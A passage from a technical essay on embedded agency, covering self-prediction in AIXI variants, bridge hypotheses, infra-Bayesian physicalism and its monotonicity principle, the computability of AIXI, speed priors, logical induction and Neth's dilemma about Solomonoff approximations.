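- The limit on questions means that agents using the inductor can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead and have to rely on self-prediction after that. Agents with a reflective oracle can plan over an infinite horizon.
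- One reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors, whereas each reflective universal inductor is tied to one prior. The paper leaves open whether a given prior has only one such inductor.

### The effect on preferences

The agents in the prisoner's dilemma may seem to have become less selfish, but their preferences haven't changed. Each still ranks its payoffs as 3, 2, 1 and 0 and cares nothing about the other's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines the value of a universe $\lambda$ after history $h$ as

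$$V_\lambda(h) = (1-\gamma)\,E_\lambda\Bigl[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,r(e_k)\,\Big|\,h\Bigr]$$

where $t$ is the present step, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $r(e_k)$ is the reward contained in percept $e_k$. The agent's own actions affect the expected value, but they are not part of what it values. Joint AIXI and Self-AIXI also maximize rewards in their percepts.

Self-prediction changes $P(e \mid a)$ in the earlier expected utility formula, $\sum_e P(e \mid a)\,u(e)$, but not $u$. A self-predicting hospital robot would still be indifferent between a living patient and a dead one if the monitor showed the same pulse. It might even get better at controlling the monitor, since it could predict how copies of itself would help.

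Self-prediction makes some further preferences possible. Suppose a designer wants the robot to avoid worlds in which an intruder takes over its commands on Friday. AIXI's programs don't produce the commands, so they can't represent the takeover, but a program that produces both actions and percepts can. A utility function like Mennen's, which scores whole programs, could give such a world a low score even if the intruder's commands happened to be the ones the robot would have chosen.

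The robot would also have to use its self-predictions when it plans, because it would misjudge what happens after Friday if it assumed that it would choose every later command itself. The designer would still have to recognize an intruder in every program. In each of these agents, the designer also decides in advance which symbols in the history are actions and which are percepts.

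## What would a model with no boundary between agent and world look like?

In a real hospital ward, a robot's camera, memory chips and motors are physical objects like the beds, and a technician can move, replace or break them. No physical event there is labeled as an action or a percept, so an agent with no fixed boundary would have to learn which events are its own perceptions and decisions.

Naturalized induction is induction by an agent whose model has no boundary between itself and the world. Bensinger treats it as an open problem and considers understanding the limits of Solomonoff-style predictors an essential step in defining it. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, he develops notes by Yudkowsky into a proposal for agents with bridge hypotheses.

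### Bridges the agent can revise

Because of its fixed bridge axiom, AIXI can't ask whether seeing a 4 might really be some pattern of bits inside the simulated world, as *The Problem with AIXI* points out. An agent with bridge hypotheses can ask this and use evidence to answer it. Bensinger's proposal is informal, but the simplest version would give each pair of a physical world $w$ and a bridge $b$ the prior weight

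$$P(w,b) \propto 2^{-\ell(w)-\ell(b)}$$

where $\ell$ is length in bits.

Suppose a technician fits a hospital robot with a new sensor that sends it 0s and 1s, without telling it what they mean. Under one bridge, which takes 10 bits to describe, a 1 means the door is open. Under another, which takes 12 bits, a 1 means the lamp is on. The robot therefore starts out 80% confident in the door bridge and 20% in the lamp bridge. Its camera then shows a closed door and a lit lamp, and the new sensor sends a 1. If the sensor is right 90% of the time, a 1 had a probability of 0.1 under the door bridge and 0.9 under the lamp bridge, so the robot's confidence in the lamp bridge rises to 0.18/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 69%.

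AIXI could learn this too, because its hypothesis space includes programs that simulate the ward and print a 1 whenever the lamp is on. AIXI and the robot differ when the technician works on the hardware that does the robot's thinking. A robot with bridge hypotheses can consider which of two chips holds its memories and keep magnets away from that chip. AIXI can't, because its memory stays intact under every hypothesis it has. Bensinger therefore wants bridges for much more than the senses, and they might link a decision to the movement that follows, or a feeling of how much memory is in use to the state of the machine.

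A hypothesis can also simplify its physics by making its bridge more complex. Bensinger illustrates this with a toy agent called Cai, which believes it is one tile in a 3×3 grid of white, black and gray tiles and perceives its neighbors as colors. In one hypothesis, each shade always looks the same to Cai, but the laws for how tiles change need several exceptions. The other has a single law (neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades), but a gray tile to the north looks black to Cai. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen but predict different futures.

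The prior has to balance the complexity of physical hypotheses against the complexity of bridges. If it penalizes elaborate bridges too little, the agent could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with each atom linked to some complicated experience. If it penalizes them too much, the agent would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own sensations. Bensinger acknowledges in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* that drawing a permanent line between physical hypotheses and bridges is risky, because a designer might get the relative penalties wrong. But he doesn't think designers can avoid the problem by fixing the bridge in advance. They aren't certain how the machine's perceptions arise from physics, and programming the machine to be certain wouldn't justify its certainty.

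Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), have a more basic objection to bridge rules of any kind. They suspect that describing where an agent is in the universe, and how its camera turns physical states into pixels, takes more bits than describing the laws of physics. If so, the true hypothesis isn't simple, which undermines the reason for preferring simple ones. Linking the agent's percepts to a clump of dust in outer space takes about as many bits as linking them to a robot, so the agent initially considers both equally plausible.

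A defender of Solomonoff induction could reply that a bridge of 1,000 bits adds at most 1,000 bits to the predictor's total loss. Kosoy and Appel answer that practical learners can lose far more. Suppose an agent earns a reward only by entering a password of 20 binary digits. The password takes 20 bits to describe, but the agent may need about a million tries to find it.

They also give an example in which bridges distort beliefs. "All the pixels go black" is a short description of an agent's percepts but a long description of a physical event. A hypothesis in which the laws of nature change as soon as the pixels go black is therefore only slightly longer than one in which they don't. The agent would take seriously the possibility that throwing a towel over its camera changes the laws of nature.

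### The updateless reply

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, suggested in a discussion of Bensinger's posts that the problem might already have a solution without bridges. His argument starts from the fact that mathematical truths have physical consequences. Fermat's last theorem implies that no computer will ever find positive whole numbers with $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for $n$ greater than 2. What a decision algorithm outputs for a given input is also a mathematical truth, and it also has consequences wherever a physical object runs that algorithm. An agent can therefore choose a map $f$ from inputs to actions by considering what would follow, in every world, if its algorithm computed $f$:

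$$f^* = \arg\max_f \sum_w P(w)\,E\bigl[U(w) \mid \text{the algorithm computes } f\bigr]$$

The agent doesn't need a separate belief about which body is its own. If a world contains three machines that run the algorithm, the choice of $f$ affects all three.

A model with no boundary between agent and world would handle the anvil problem. In any world where the agent drops an anvil on its processor, less of what happens afterwards depends on its algorithm, so it has fewer ways to achieve its goals. The utility function $U$ also scores whole worlds instead of percepts, so the agent isn't a preference solipsist.

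Yudkowsky thought this might settle one aspect of the bridge problem, but not all of it. One of his objections concerned the inputs of $f$. Dai thought the agent could encode its sensory data in a standard digital format before applying the map, but Yudkowsky asked what happens when somebody adds a sensor. If the camera gives four possible readings and the new sensor adds a 0 or a 1, there are eight combinations, and a map written for four readings has no entry for any of them. The agent might build a successor with a larger map, but how an agent can justify trusting its successor was also unsolved. Yudkowsky found it more natural to let the agent treat any event in its memory as an observation.

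The formula also works only if the agent can recognize its own algorithm in a world made of atoms. Dai replied that any general intelligence has to solve this anyway, because it must be able to tell whether some machine is searching for counterexamples to Fermat's theorem. Yudkowsky didn't accept reducing a problem to another unsolved problem as a solution. But the reduction lets researchers ask what it means for a physical world to run a given program, which is a more definite question than how sensations relate to matter.

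### An agent made of bits

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring embed an agent in its universe to various degrees. In their most extreme model, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. It has no input or output channel, and the universe's program can overwrite any of its bits.

One way to score such an agent is to consider what happens after somebody writes a string of bits $s$ on the tape:

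$$V(s) = \sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\,u(q,s)$$

Here $q$ runs over programs that might compute the universe, and $u(q,s)$ is the utility of everything that follows when $q$ starts with $s$ on its tape. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one does not maximize over later actions. If a magnet scrambles the robot's memory in some universe, $u$ scores what the scrambled robot does.

Wyeth and Hutter think the extreme model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. A string of bits can be a planner, a stored table or random noise. A designer who can evaluate the formula can use it to rank these strings, but the formula does not describe how the chosen string learns or makes decisions once it is running.

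### Choosing with an incomplete model

An agent that is smaller than its world can't hold a full description of that world. Reflective oracles avoid this problem only for agents with unlimited computing power. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel had already proposed as an alternative to AIXI's way of reasoning, replaces full descriptions with incomplete models, such as the rule about hospital alarms above. An incomplete model is a convex set $\Theta$ of probability distributions, so if it contains two distributions, it also contains every mixture of them.

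To choose an action, the agent considers the worst distribution in the set. If $L$ is a loss function, where lower is better, the value of an action under $\Theta$ is

$$\Theta(L) = \max_{\theta\in\Theta}\sum_x \theta(x)\,L(x)$$

and the agent picks the action with the lowest value. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* uses a slightly more general definition, in which the probabilities may add up to less than 1.

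Suppose a robot has to deliver blood to an operating room. Its model allows any probability between 20% and 40% that the main corridor is blocked, which would delay it by 10 minutes. A side corridor always adds 3 minutes. In the worst case, the expected delay in the main corridor is 0.4 × 10 = 4 minutes, so the robot takes the side corridor. A Bayesian robot that assigned a 25% probability to a blockage would expect a delay of 2.5 minutes in the main corridor and would go that way.

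In return for its caution, the robot gets a guarantee that its expected loss won't exceed the calculated worst case, as long as the true probability is within its range. This holds no matter what determines where in the range the probability falls. The robot learns by removing distributions from its set, which can only lower the worst-case loss or leave it the same. For example, if it finds out that the probability is at most 28%, the worst case for the main corridor falls to 2.8 minutes and it changes its route.

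If the model allowed any probability, the main corridor's worst case would be the full 10 minutes. A robot whose model left every outcome of every action open would have no reason to prefer one action to another, so this method needs models that constrain the events the agent cares about.

### Which programs does the world run?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism uses incomplete models to answer the question that the exchange between Dai and Yudkowsky left open. Each hypothesis covers a set $\Phi$ of possible physical states and a set $\Gamma$ of possible lists of outputs for a finite collection of programs. The agent doesn't know in advance what all these programs output, so most of the lists in $\Gamma$ contain mistakes. The hypothesis is an incomplete model $\Theta$ of how the lists and the physical states are related. $\Phi$ can differ between hypotheses, so one may describe the world in terms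 of atoms and another in terms of quantum fields.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) uses 7 × 9 to explain what it means for a world to run a program. Let $\alpha$ be the set of all lists in $\Gamma$ that are consistent with everything that physically happens. If every list in $\alpha$ gives 63 for 7 × 9, the world runs this computation. If one list gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing physical depends on the answer. In that world, nobody has worked it out on a calculator or in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

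The bridge transform is a procedure that works out which sets $\alpha$ a hypothesis allows. It tests each case by changing the results of programs while keeping the physical state fixed. Every change that stays within $\alpha$ must lead to something the hypothesis already allowed. Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, the agent has no idea which, and a display shows a digit.

| Hypothesis about the display | Pairs of result and digit that it allows | Can the program be idle? |
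|---|---|---|
| It shows the program's result | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | No, because changing the result with the digit fixed gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) |
| It always shows 0 | (0, 0) and (1, 0) | Yes, because changing the result gives another allowed pair |

The answer can also be probabilistic. Suppose a lamp is lit 30% of the time if the program outputs 0 and 80% of the time if it outputs 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 for "lit" and 0.2 for "unlit", so the lamp can behave the same way regardless of the output in at most half of all cases. The probability that the program is idle is therefore at most 0.5. Kosoy and Appel show that, in general, this probability is at most 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ.

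The transform can find idle programs only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about their results, meaning it assigns them no definite probability. Suppose instead that the agent assigns a probability of 50% to each result, and the display always shows 0. If the program were idle, the test would allow every result of 0 to become a 1. This would put all the probability on the pair (1, 0), but the hypothesis gives that pair only 50%. The program would therefore count as running even though the display ignores it. Kosoy explains that with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, more or less every program is always running.

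The agent's own source code is one of the programs, and this removes the need for a bridge to the agent's body. The agent is located wherever the world runs its code on some history of actions and observations. To evaluate a policy $\pi$, it applies the transform to its hypotheses, keeps only the cases in which its code behaves as $\pi$ requires, and takes the worst case:

$$\text{loss}(\pi) = \max_{\theta\,\in\,\text{Br}(\Theta)\,\cap\,C^\pi} E_\theta\bigl[L(\gamma,\alpha)\bigr]$$

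Here $\text{Br}(\Theta)$ is the result of the bridge transform, $C^\pi$ is the set of cases consistent with the policy, and $\gamma$ is the true list of results. This resembles updateless decision theory, but Dai's formula covers every copy of the algorithm, including a copy that somebody has started with false memories. Kosoy and Appel require the agent's code to follow $\pi$ only on histories that the world has actually run, because an agent that couldn't trust its memories would be unable to learn.

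### Preferences about programs

The loss function $L(\gamma,\alpha)$ depends only on what programs output and on which of them the world runs, not on atoms, quantum fields or any other part of $\Phi$. An agent can therefore replace its physical theory without an ontological crisis, and it can care about things it never observes.

In the hospital example, the designer might choose a program that computes the patient's experience of recovering. A living patient's brain runs this program, so the state of the ward depends on its output. A monitor stuck on a healthy pulse shows the same reading whatever the program outputs. The agent can therefore prefer the living patient even if its percepts are identical in both cases.

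The designer could instead keep a coarse model with concepts such as "patient" and require every hypothesis to include a map to that model. Kosoy and Appel reject this because the map is another bridge rule. A hypothesis that includes the map needs few extra bits to tie a law of physics to the agent's values. In their example, a fundamental constant doubles if all the paperclips are red.

Kosoy and Appel's alternative still requires someone to translate human goals into programs. In the comments on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy said that the theory deals with changes of ontology by declaring facts about computations to be the correct ontology, then offering ways to translate other ontologies into it. Kosoy and Appel work out how an agent could care about gliders, which are moving patterns in the Game of Life, a simple grid world with known rules. Health is much harder because nobody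 has a program that defines it. Their method also assumes that whatever matters about a patient is a fact about computation, which is disputed in the philosophy of mind.

### Why the agent can't want a program to stay idle

The display example leaves out a limitation of the bridge transform, which can establish that a world must run a program but never that a world doesn't run it. Even if the display always shows 0, the transform still allows the program to be running.

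Suppose a computer holds a detailed simulation of a patient in agony, which the agent can start or erase. If the agent starts the simulation, the world certainly runs it. If the agent erases it, then under the transform the simulation may be idle, or the world may run it somewhere else. The following table compares an agent that loses 10 if the simulation runs with one that loses 10 if it doesn't.

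| Action | What the transform allows | Worst loss if running costs 10 | Worst loss if not running costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Running | 10 | **0** |
| Erase | Running or idle | 10 | 10 |

The agent that wants the simulation to run starts it, but the agent that wants to prevent it has the same worst case whatever it does, so the preference its designer gave it can't affect its choice.

This holds for every loss function. Since the transform always allows more programs to be running, the worst case under any loss function $L$ is the same as the worst case under

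$$\bar L(\gamma,\alpha) = \max_{\alpha'\subseteq\alpha,\;\gamma\in\alpha'} L(\gamma,\alpha')$$

where a smaller set $\alpha'$ means that the world runs more. The function $\bar L$ never goes up when the world runs more programs. Kosoy and Appel conclude that designers might as well use only loss functions with this property, and they call the requirement the monotonicity principle.

In the comments, Kosoy gives the example of a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Suppose the agent's loss is 10 with neither experience, 6 with only the red one, and 8 with only the green one. Its loss with both can then be at most 6. The designer can give the green room almost no value, but can't give it negative value.

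The principle also implies that the destruction of everything the agent cares about is always the worst outcome, and that creating another world, cut off from this one, can never make things worse. For a selfish agent, this means that death is the worst outcome and extra copies of itself never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel's loss function for such an agent counts only the best-off copy, so the agent wouldn't mind if its other copies suffered. The function treats a copy's early death as the worst way that copy's life could have continued.

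A wider hypothesis space thus came with a narrower range of preferences, at least in this respect. Mennen's version of AIXI can't represent damage to its own memory, but its utility function can rank a world with the simulation below one without it. The physicalist agent's hypotheses include its own hardware and the programs that run on it, but it can't act on that ranking. This is the clearest exception to Bensinger's expectation that preferences would widen along with the hypothesis space.

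### The reason for the principle

Kosoy and Appel chose a transform that can't rule programs out because an agent may always discover finer detail. Suppose the agent describes a display only by the digit it shows, and the digit doesn't depend on a certain program. A more detailed description might show that the voltage behind the digit does depend on it. If the agent had concluded from the coarse description that the program was idle, the finer one would contradict it. With the original transform, the agent leaves open whether the program is running, and the new detail removes one of the two possibilities. More information then always narrows the agent's uncertainty, as it did for the robot that learned about the blocked corridor.

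But most people think some lives and some worlds are worse than nothing, and it seems coherent to think so. When a reader asked how the framework could describe humans, given that people easily imagine outcomes worse than death, Kosoy replied that she didn't know. Kosoy and Appel had already listed four possible responses, which they ranked roughly from most to least plausible:

1. Perfect physicalists have to obey the principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists. Evolution gave people no reason to stop treating their own minds as special, so a separate theory may be necessary for Cartesian agents in a physical universe.
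2. The formalism is wrong. One could keep only the cases in which the world runs as little as possible, but they expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn.
3. An agent can never be certain that death is final, because it has never died before. Someone who seems to prefer death to suffering may just give some probability to an afterlife.
4. People should accept the principle, strange consequences included.

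The third response is that a preference for death reflects a belief about what follows it. This seems less convincing when someone wants to prevent a distant simulation from running, since their own survival isn't at stake. A year later, Kosoy still considered the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the framework. Every solution she knew required accepting some strange philosophical conclusion, but physicalism remained her best guess about naturalized induction.

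### A conservative transform

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* develops the idea in the second response. Of the cases the original bridge transform allows, its "conservative" version keeps those in which the world runs as little as possible, along with the variations needed for mathematical consistency. If the agent erases the simulation, the conservative transform allows only the case in which the simulation is idle. The worst loss is then 0 for erasing it and 10 for starting it, so an agent that wants to prevent the agony can act on that preference. A selfish agent can also consider all its copies instead of only the best-off one.

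The conservative transform has the drawback that Kosoy and Appel had predicted. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives a counterexample with a single possible physical state and a program that outputs 1 or 2. Suppose the agent knows nothing about how the program is connected to physics. The original transform allows every combination, but the conservative transform makes the agent certain that there is no connection. If the agent then learns by pure mathematics that the program outputs 1, only one list of results remains, so every list in $\alpha$ gives the same result and the program counts as running.

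The agent has gained information, yet it now accepts a possibility it had excluded. If it loses 10 whenever this program runs, its worst-case loss rises from 0 to 10 only because it has done some mathematics. An agent might therefore have a reason to avoid learning, although the counterexample alone doesn't show how often this would matter.

Computing a program is one way of making the world run it, so an agent that wants to avoid creating suffering minds inside its own calculations may be unable to investigate hypotheses that contain them. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* suggests that designers may have to let the agent risk creating such minds on a single trusted computer.

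Neither version of the theory yet has proofs about how well a physicalist agent learns, which the 2025 post calls the biggest remaining gap. Kosoy and Appel also saw no obvious way to define a physicalist AIXI, because their framework evaluates agents by their source code and AIXI has none that a computer could run. The formal guarantees that researchers hope to prove will also require assumptions, such as an uncorrupted memory. A physicalist robot can represent a magnet that scrambles its memory chip, but the guarantees would no longer cover the robot after that happened.

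## What does a wider hypothesis space cost in computation?

No computer can run AIXI or any other agent whose predictor dominates every computable world. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) study how close a computer could get, using the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how far they are from being computable. They argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary computer could approximate it.

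### How far each ideal is from a computer

| Model | Hypotheses | Level | What a computer could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's prior | All programs, including those that fall silent | Approachable from below | Estimates that only rise toward the right value |
| Solomonoff's conditional predictions | The same | Limit computable | Estimates that may rise or fall but settle in the end |
| AIXI | All environments that a program can approach from below | Not computable, and at most one level above limit computable | Perhaps nothing that settles; a machine with a halting oracle could make guesses that do |
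| Nearly optimal AIXI | The same | Limit computable | Guesses at a good enough action that settle in the end |
| Reflective AIXI | Programs that may consult a reflective oracle, including agents like itself | Limit computable | Estimates of the odds of each action that settle in the end |

To approximate Solomonoff's prior for a string, a computer can run all programs in parallel. Whenever an $n$-bit program prints the string, the computer adds $2^{-n}$ to its total. The total never goes down, but the computer can't compute how far it still is from the true value. A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so its estimate can rise or fall as the programs run.

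Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine defines its prior. If a program could compute AIXI's choices, another program could simulate AIXI and give a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do. After the agent's first departure from AIXI's policy, it would give a reward of 1 in every cycle. This environment would be in AIXI's hypothesis space with some weight $w$. AIXI learns to predict the reward it receives under its own policy, so its expected value would eventually fall below $w$. Departing is worth at least $w$, so AIXI would depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

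It is less certain how far above the computable level AIXI lies. The paper's abstract says that AIXI is not limit computable, but its theorems about AIXI itself don't rule out limit computability when each reward counts as it arrives. The result that does rule it out concerns an agent that knows it is in one specially built environment. *On the Computability of AIXI* proves that AIXI is not limit computable for some universal machines, but only under Hutter's original definition of value for an unlimited lifetime, which assumes that the agent survives forever.

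### Why the reflective agent does better

Known results suggest that reflective AIXI is easier to compute than AIXI, even though it can represent agents as powerful as itself, which AIXI can't. Wyeth and Hutter note that reflective AIXI has an anytime algorithm, a program that people can stop at any time to get its current answer, and that nobody has shown that exact AIXI has one.

The difference lies partly in how the two agents handle ties. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0.5. The computation might estimate their values as 0.49 and 0.51 at one stage, then 0.502 and 0.499 at the next. If the lead keeps changing, a program that reports the current leader never settles on an action. A nearly optimal agent avoids this by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. Reflective AIXI's oracle can answer at random when actions are tied, so the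 computation only has to settle on some probability for each answer. The oracle also fills in missing probability, so the agent can calculate values to any accuracy given the oracle's answers.

Ties between actions make exact optimality difficult to compute, even for an agent that knows its world. Leike and Hutter show that in a known, computable world that never ends, a nearly optimal policy is computable, but they show only that an exactly optimal one is limit computable. For a nearly optimal agent, not knowing which program describes the world therefore raises the difficulty by one level, from computable to limit computable. Adding agents like itself to the hypothesis space doesn't raise it further.

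Removing hypotheses can even make predictions harder to compute. A designer might want to discard programs that stop printing and keep only those that print forever. To do this, a computer would have to establish that a program prints another symbol after every symbol it has printed, which takes infinitely many checks. Leike and Hutter prove that, for some universal machines, predictions from this smaller class are no longer limit computable. Normalization keeps the programs that stop printing, and its predictions remain limit computable.

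Better exploration doesn't raise the level of computability needed either. AIXI may never try an action that looks dangerous under its prior. Leike and Hutter describe a limit-computable agent that explores whenever it expects to learn more than a slowly shrinking threshold. In every computable environment, including those that involve chance, the average gap between its value and the best possible value tends to zero if its discount function meets a technical condition.

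### Why limit computable is far from usable

A limit-computable agent's guesses eventually settle, but we can't tell at any stage of the computation how close they are to the answer. Leike and Hutter show how serious this is with an environment in which the agent must at some point choose between two options. The first gives a reward of 0.5 in every later cycle. The second gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle if a certain computer search ever succeeds, and otherwise the environment ends.

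The proof uses a prior that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and all others together a weight of 1/8. If the search succeeds, the second option leads by 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 in this environment. The others can reduce that lead by at most 1/8, which leaves at least 1/8. If the search fails, the first option leads by at least as much. An agent that has to come within 1/9 of the best value must therefore choose correctly. To do so, it has to know whether the search will ever succeed, which no program can work out for every search.

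An anytime algorithm could choose the first option until the search succeeds and then switch. This choice is right if the search never succeeds, but if the search succeeds after $10^{100}$ steps, the algorithm gives the wrong answer until then. A robot that has to act after a billion steps has no general way to tell which case it is in.

### AIXItl

AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant of AIXI, considers only decision programs of at most $l$ bits that use at most $t$ steps per cycle. It first searches for proofs that a program never overestimates the reward it will earn. In each cycle, it runs every program for which it found such a proof and follows the one with the highest estimate.

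There are about $2^l$ programs to run for $t$ steps each, so a cycle takes about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. The following table assumes that $t$ is 1 and that the computer performs $10^{18}$ steps per second.

| Maximum length $l$ | Steps per cycle | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 0.001 seconds |
| 100 bits | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | 40,000 years |
| 1,000 bits | $1.1 \times 10^{301}$ | $3 \times 10^{275}$ years |

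A thousand bits is only 125 characters of text, and a program that gets one step per cycle can do almost nothing. Each extra bit of permitted program length doubles the computation. If describing a robot's place in the physical world takes 100 extra bits, including such descriptions multiplies the computation by about $10^{30}$.

AIXItl is also too large for its own class. It always exceeds the time limit, because it needs about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps and each program it considers gets only $t$. Bensinger attributed the problem to the length of AIXItl's program, but the program needn't be long. Beyond a fixed part, it mainly has to store numbers such as $l$ and $t$, and writing down 1,000 takes only 10 bits.

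Suppose two hospital robots both run AIXItl with $l$ at 1,000. A program that one robot considers would need about $10^{301}$ times its time limit to simulate a single decision by the other. The robot might still predict its partner with a shortcut, such as "it always fetches supplies", but there may be no shortcut that works.

### Speed priors

A less abrupt way to save computation is to penalize slow programs without excluding them. Jürgen Schmidhuber (2002) proposed this in *The Speed Prior*. Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter (2016) studied a variant in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, in which the probability of a string $x$ is

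$$S(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps program $p$ takes to print $x$. Suppose a 20-bit program takes a million steps to print the data so far and a 30-bit program takes a thousand. Solomonoff's prior favors the shorter program by 1,024 to 1. The speed prior divides that advantage by 1,000, which leaves the two almost equal.

The predictor no longer dominates each program with a fixed constant, because a program's weight falls as its running time grows. If a program of $\ell$ bits prints the true sequence and takes $t(n)$ steps for the first $n$ symbols, the predictor's total loss is at most

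$$\ell + \log_2 t(n)$$

bits. For a 20-bit program that takes $n^2$ steps, this is about 40 bits after a thousand symbols and 60 bits after a million. The average loss per symbol still tends to zero. For a program that takes $2^n$ steps, the limit is $20 + n$ bits, which is worse than the $n$ bits one would lose by guessing with a coin.

The speed prior thus loses its guarantee for worlds that are slow to compute. Filan and colleagues prove that their variant of the speed prior learns sequences whose probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. Their prior can be computed in doubly exponential time but not in polynomial time. If it took exactly $2^{2^n}$ steps, a prediction after ten symbols would take about $10^{308}$ steps.

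This gap also affects whether a speed-prior agent can represent agents like itself. A program that runs a copy of the predictor may be short, so it has some weight at every finite stage. But if its running time is $2^{2^n}$, the bound on the loss would be at least $2^n$ bits, which guarantees nothing. The diagonal argument applies to every computable predictor, so the problem is not just a weak bound.

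Some researchers also hope that a speed prior would give less weight to hostile hypotheses, though this concerns safety more than computation.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) instead limits the competitors a predictor is judged against. Solomonoff's predictor has to do nearly as well as every hypothesis in its class, while a logical inductor only has to avoid being exploited by trading strategies that run in polynomial time.

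A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about what programs will print. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true. Traders are efficient programs that buy and sell these shares based on the prices. The inductor must set its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited loss.

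Suppose an efficient program generates an endless list of provable sentences, and the inductor keeps pricing them at 0.9. A trader can buy one share, wait for a proof, collect 1 and buy another. It never risks more than its first 0.9 and gains 0.1 each time, so its profits grow without limit. The prices of such sentences must therefore approach 1, even if proving each sentence takes far longer than generating it.

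Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that satisfies this condition and prove that its prices converge to beliefs that dominate Solomonoff's prior. On any particular day, though, the prices may contradict each other and fail to reflect patterns that take too long to recognize. No program can calculate in general how long to wait for accurate prices, because such a program could separate all provable sentences from all refutable ones, which is known to be impossible.

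The guarantees about a logical inductor's average error are also limited. Kusum compares them with the reflective predictor's calibration, which holds on every sequence. One result for logical inductors guarantees only that the average error keeps returning close to zero. Another guarantees that it converges to zero, but only if the inductor receives suitable feedback.

A logical inductor can represent reasoners like itself, because its sentences can refer to any program, including its own. One example is the sentence "Today's price of this sentence is below 0.5", which is true if its price is below 0.5 and false otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of such sentences approach 0.5. Traders can't profit from the paradox because they have to adjust their orders gradually as prices change, so they can't reverse them at an exact threshold. A reflective oracle similarly gives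 the contrarian program even odds, but an ordinary computer can calculate the inductor's prices.

But the inductor isn't an agent. To make it one, a designer would have to add a utility function and a way to judge actions the agent doesn't take, and the guarantee against traders provides neither.

### Neth's dilemma

Critics often object that Solomonoff prediction depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine, and defenders reply that predictors based on different machines almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. Critics also object that none of these predictors is computable, and defenders reply that computers can approximate them. The philosopher Sven Neth argues that these two replies undermine each other.

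The predictions of different Solomonoff predictors converge because each predictor dominates the others, so none gives zero probability to a sequence that another gives positive probability. By the diagonal argument, every computable predictor whose probabilities add up to 1 gives zero probability to some computable sequence. Two computable approximations can give zero probability to different sequences, and then their predictions are not guaranteed to converge.

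Laplace's rule, for example, never gives the next symbol of 101010... a probability above one half. A second computable predictor might start with probability one half on Laplace's rule and one half on "10 forever". After the first 20 symbols, its odds are about 3.9 million to 1 in favor of "10 forever", while Laplace's rule still gives the next symbol a probability of exactly one half. On the same data, the second predictor gives the pattern a probability close to one of continuing forever and Laplace's rule gives it zero, and more data increase this disagreement.

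Neth concludes that a defender can keep the guarantee of agreement only by using a method that no computer can carry out. A defender who uses a computable approximation instead has to justify the choice of machine and of approximation, because evidence may never eliminate the difference those choices make.

One reply is to allow only approximations that rule out the same sequences. But the designer would then have to assume, before seeing any data, that certain computable patterns never occur, and Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid such assumptions. Another reply is that the agent's real beliefs are the Solomonoff probabilities, and the approximation is only a tool for calculating them. Neth doubts that a physical machine could have beliefs that no program can compute, since its behavior would depend only on the approximation.

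A third possibility is to compare predictors only with other usable methods. Sterkenburg considers this more plausible than assuming that nature is computable, because people who design prediction methods are limited to computable ones whether or not nature is computable. But a mixture of all computable predictors isn't computable, so a designer couldn't use it.

Subjective Bayesians think that any prior reflects substantive assumptions, so they can easily accept Neth's conclusion. This seems the most defensible reply, but it means giving up the claim that the prior is universal.

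Reflective predictors face the same dilemma. They aren't computable, and the designer has to choose an oracle as well as a machine. The problem that Wyeth and colleagues raise for agents with different oracles applies here too, so two such predictors might never agree.

### Which preferences a computable class leaves out

Cutting the hypothesis space can stop some of the agent's preferences from affecting what it does, even though its utility function stays the same. Preferences between options of almost equal value are the first to lose their effect. Suppose a nearly optimal agent scores saving $N$ lives as $N/(N+1{,}000{,}000)$ and accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best. Saving 10,000 people adds only about 0.0099, so the agent may let them all die. Leike and Hutter point out that the margin can shrink toward zero over time at any computable rate while the agent stays limit computable,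 so a designer can reduce this loss in theory.

A speed prior affects preferences about large populations. Suppose a world with $N$ people takes at least $N$ steps to simulate, and the agent counts only people who have been simulated by the time of its last percept. Each program then contributes at most

$$N \cdot \frac{2^{-\ell}}{t} \;\le\; 2^{-\ell}$$

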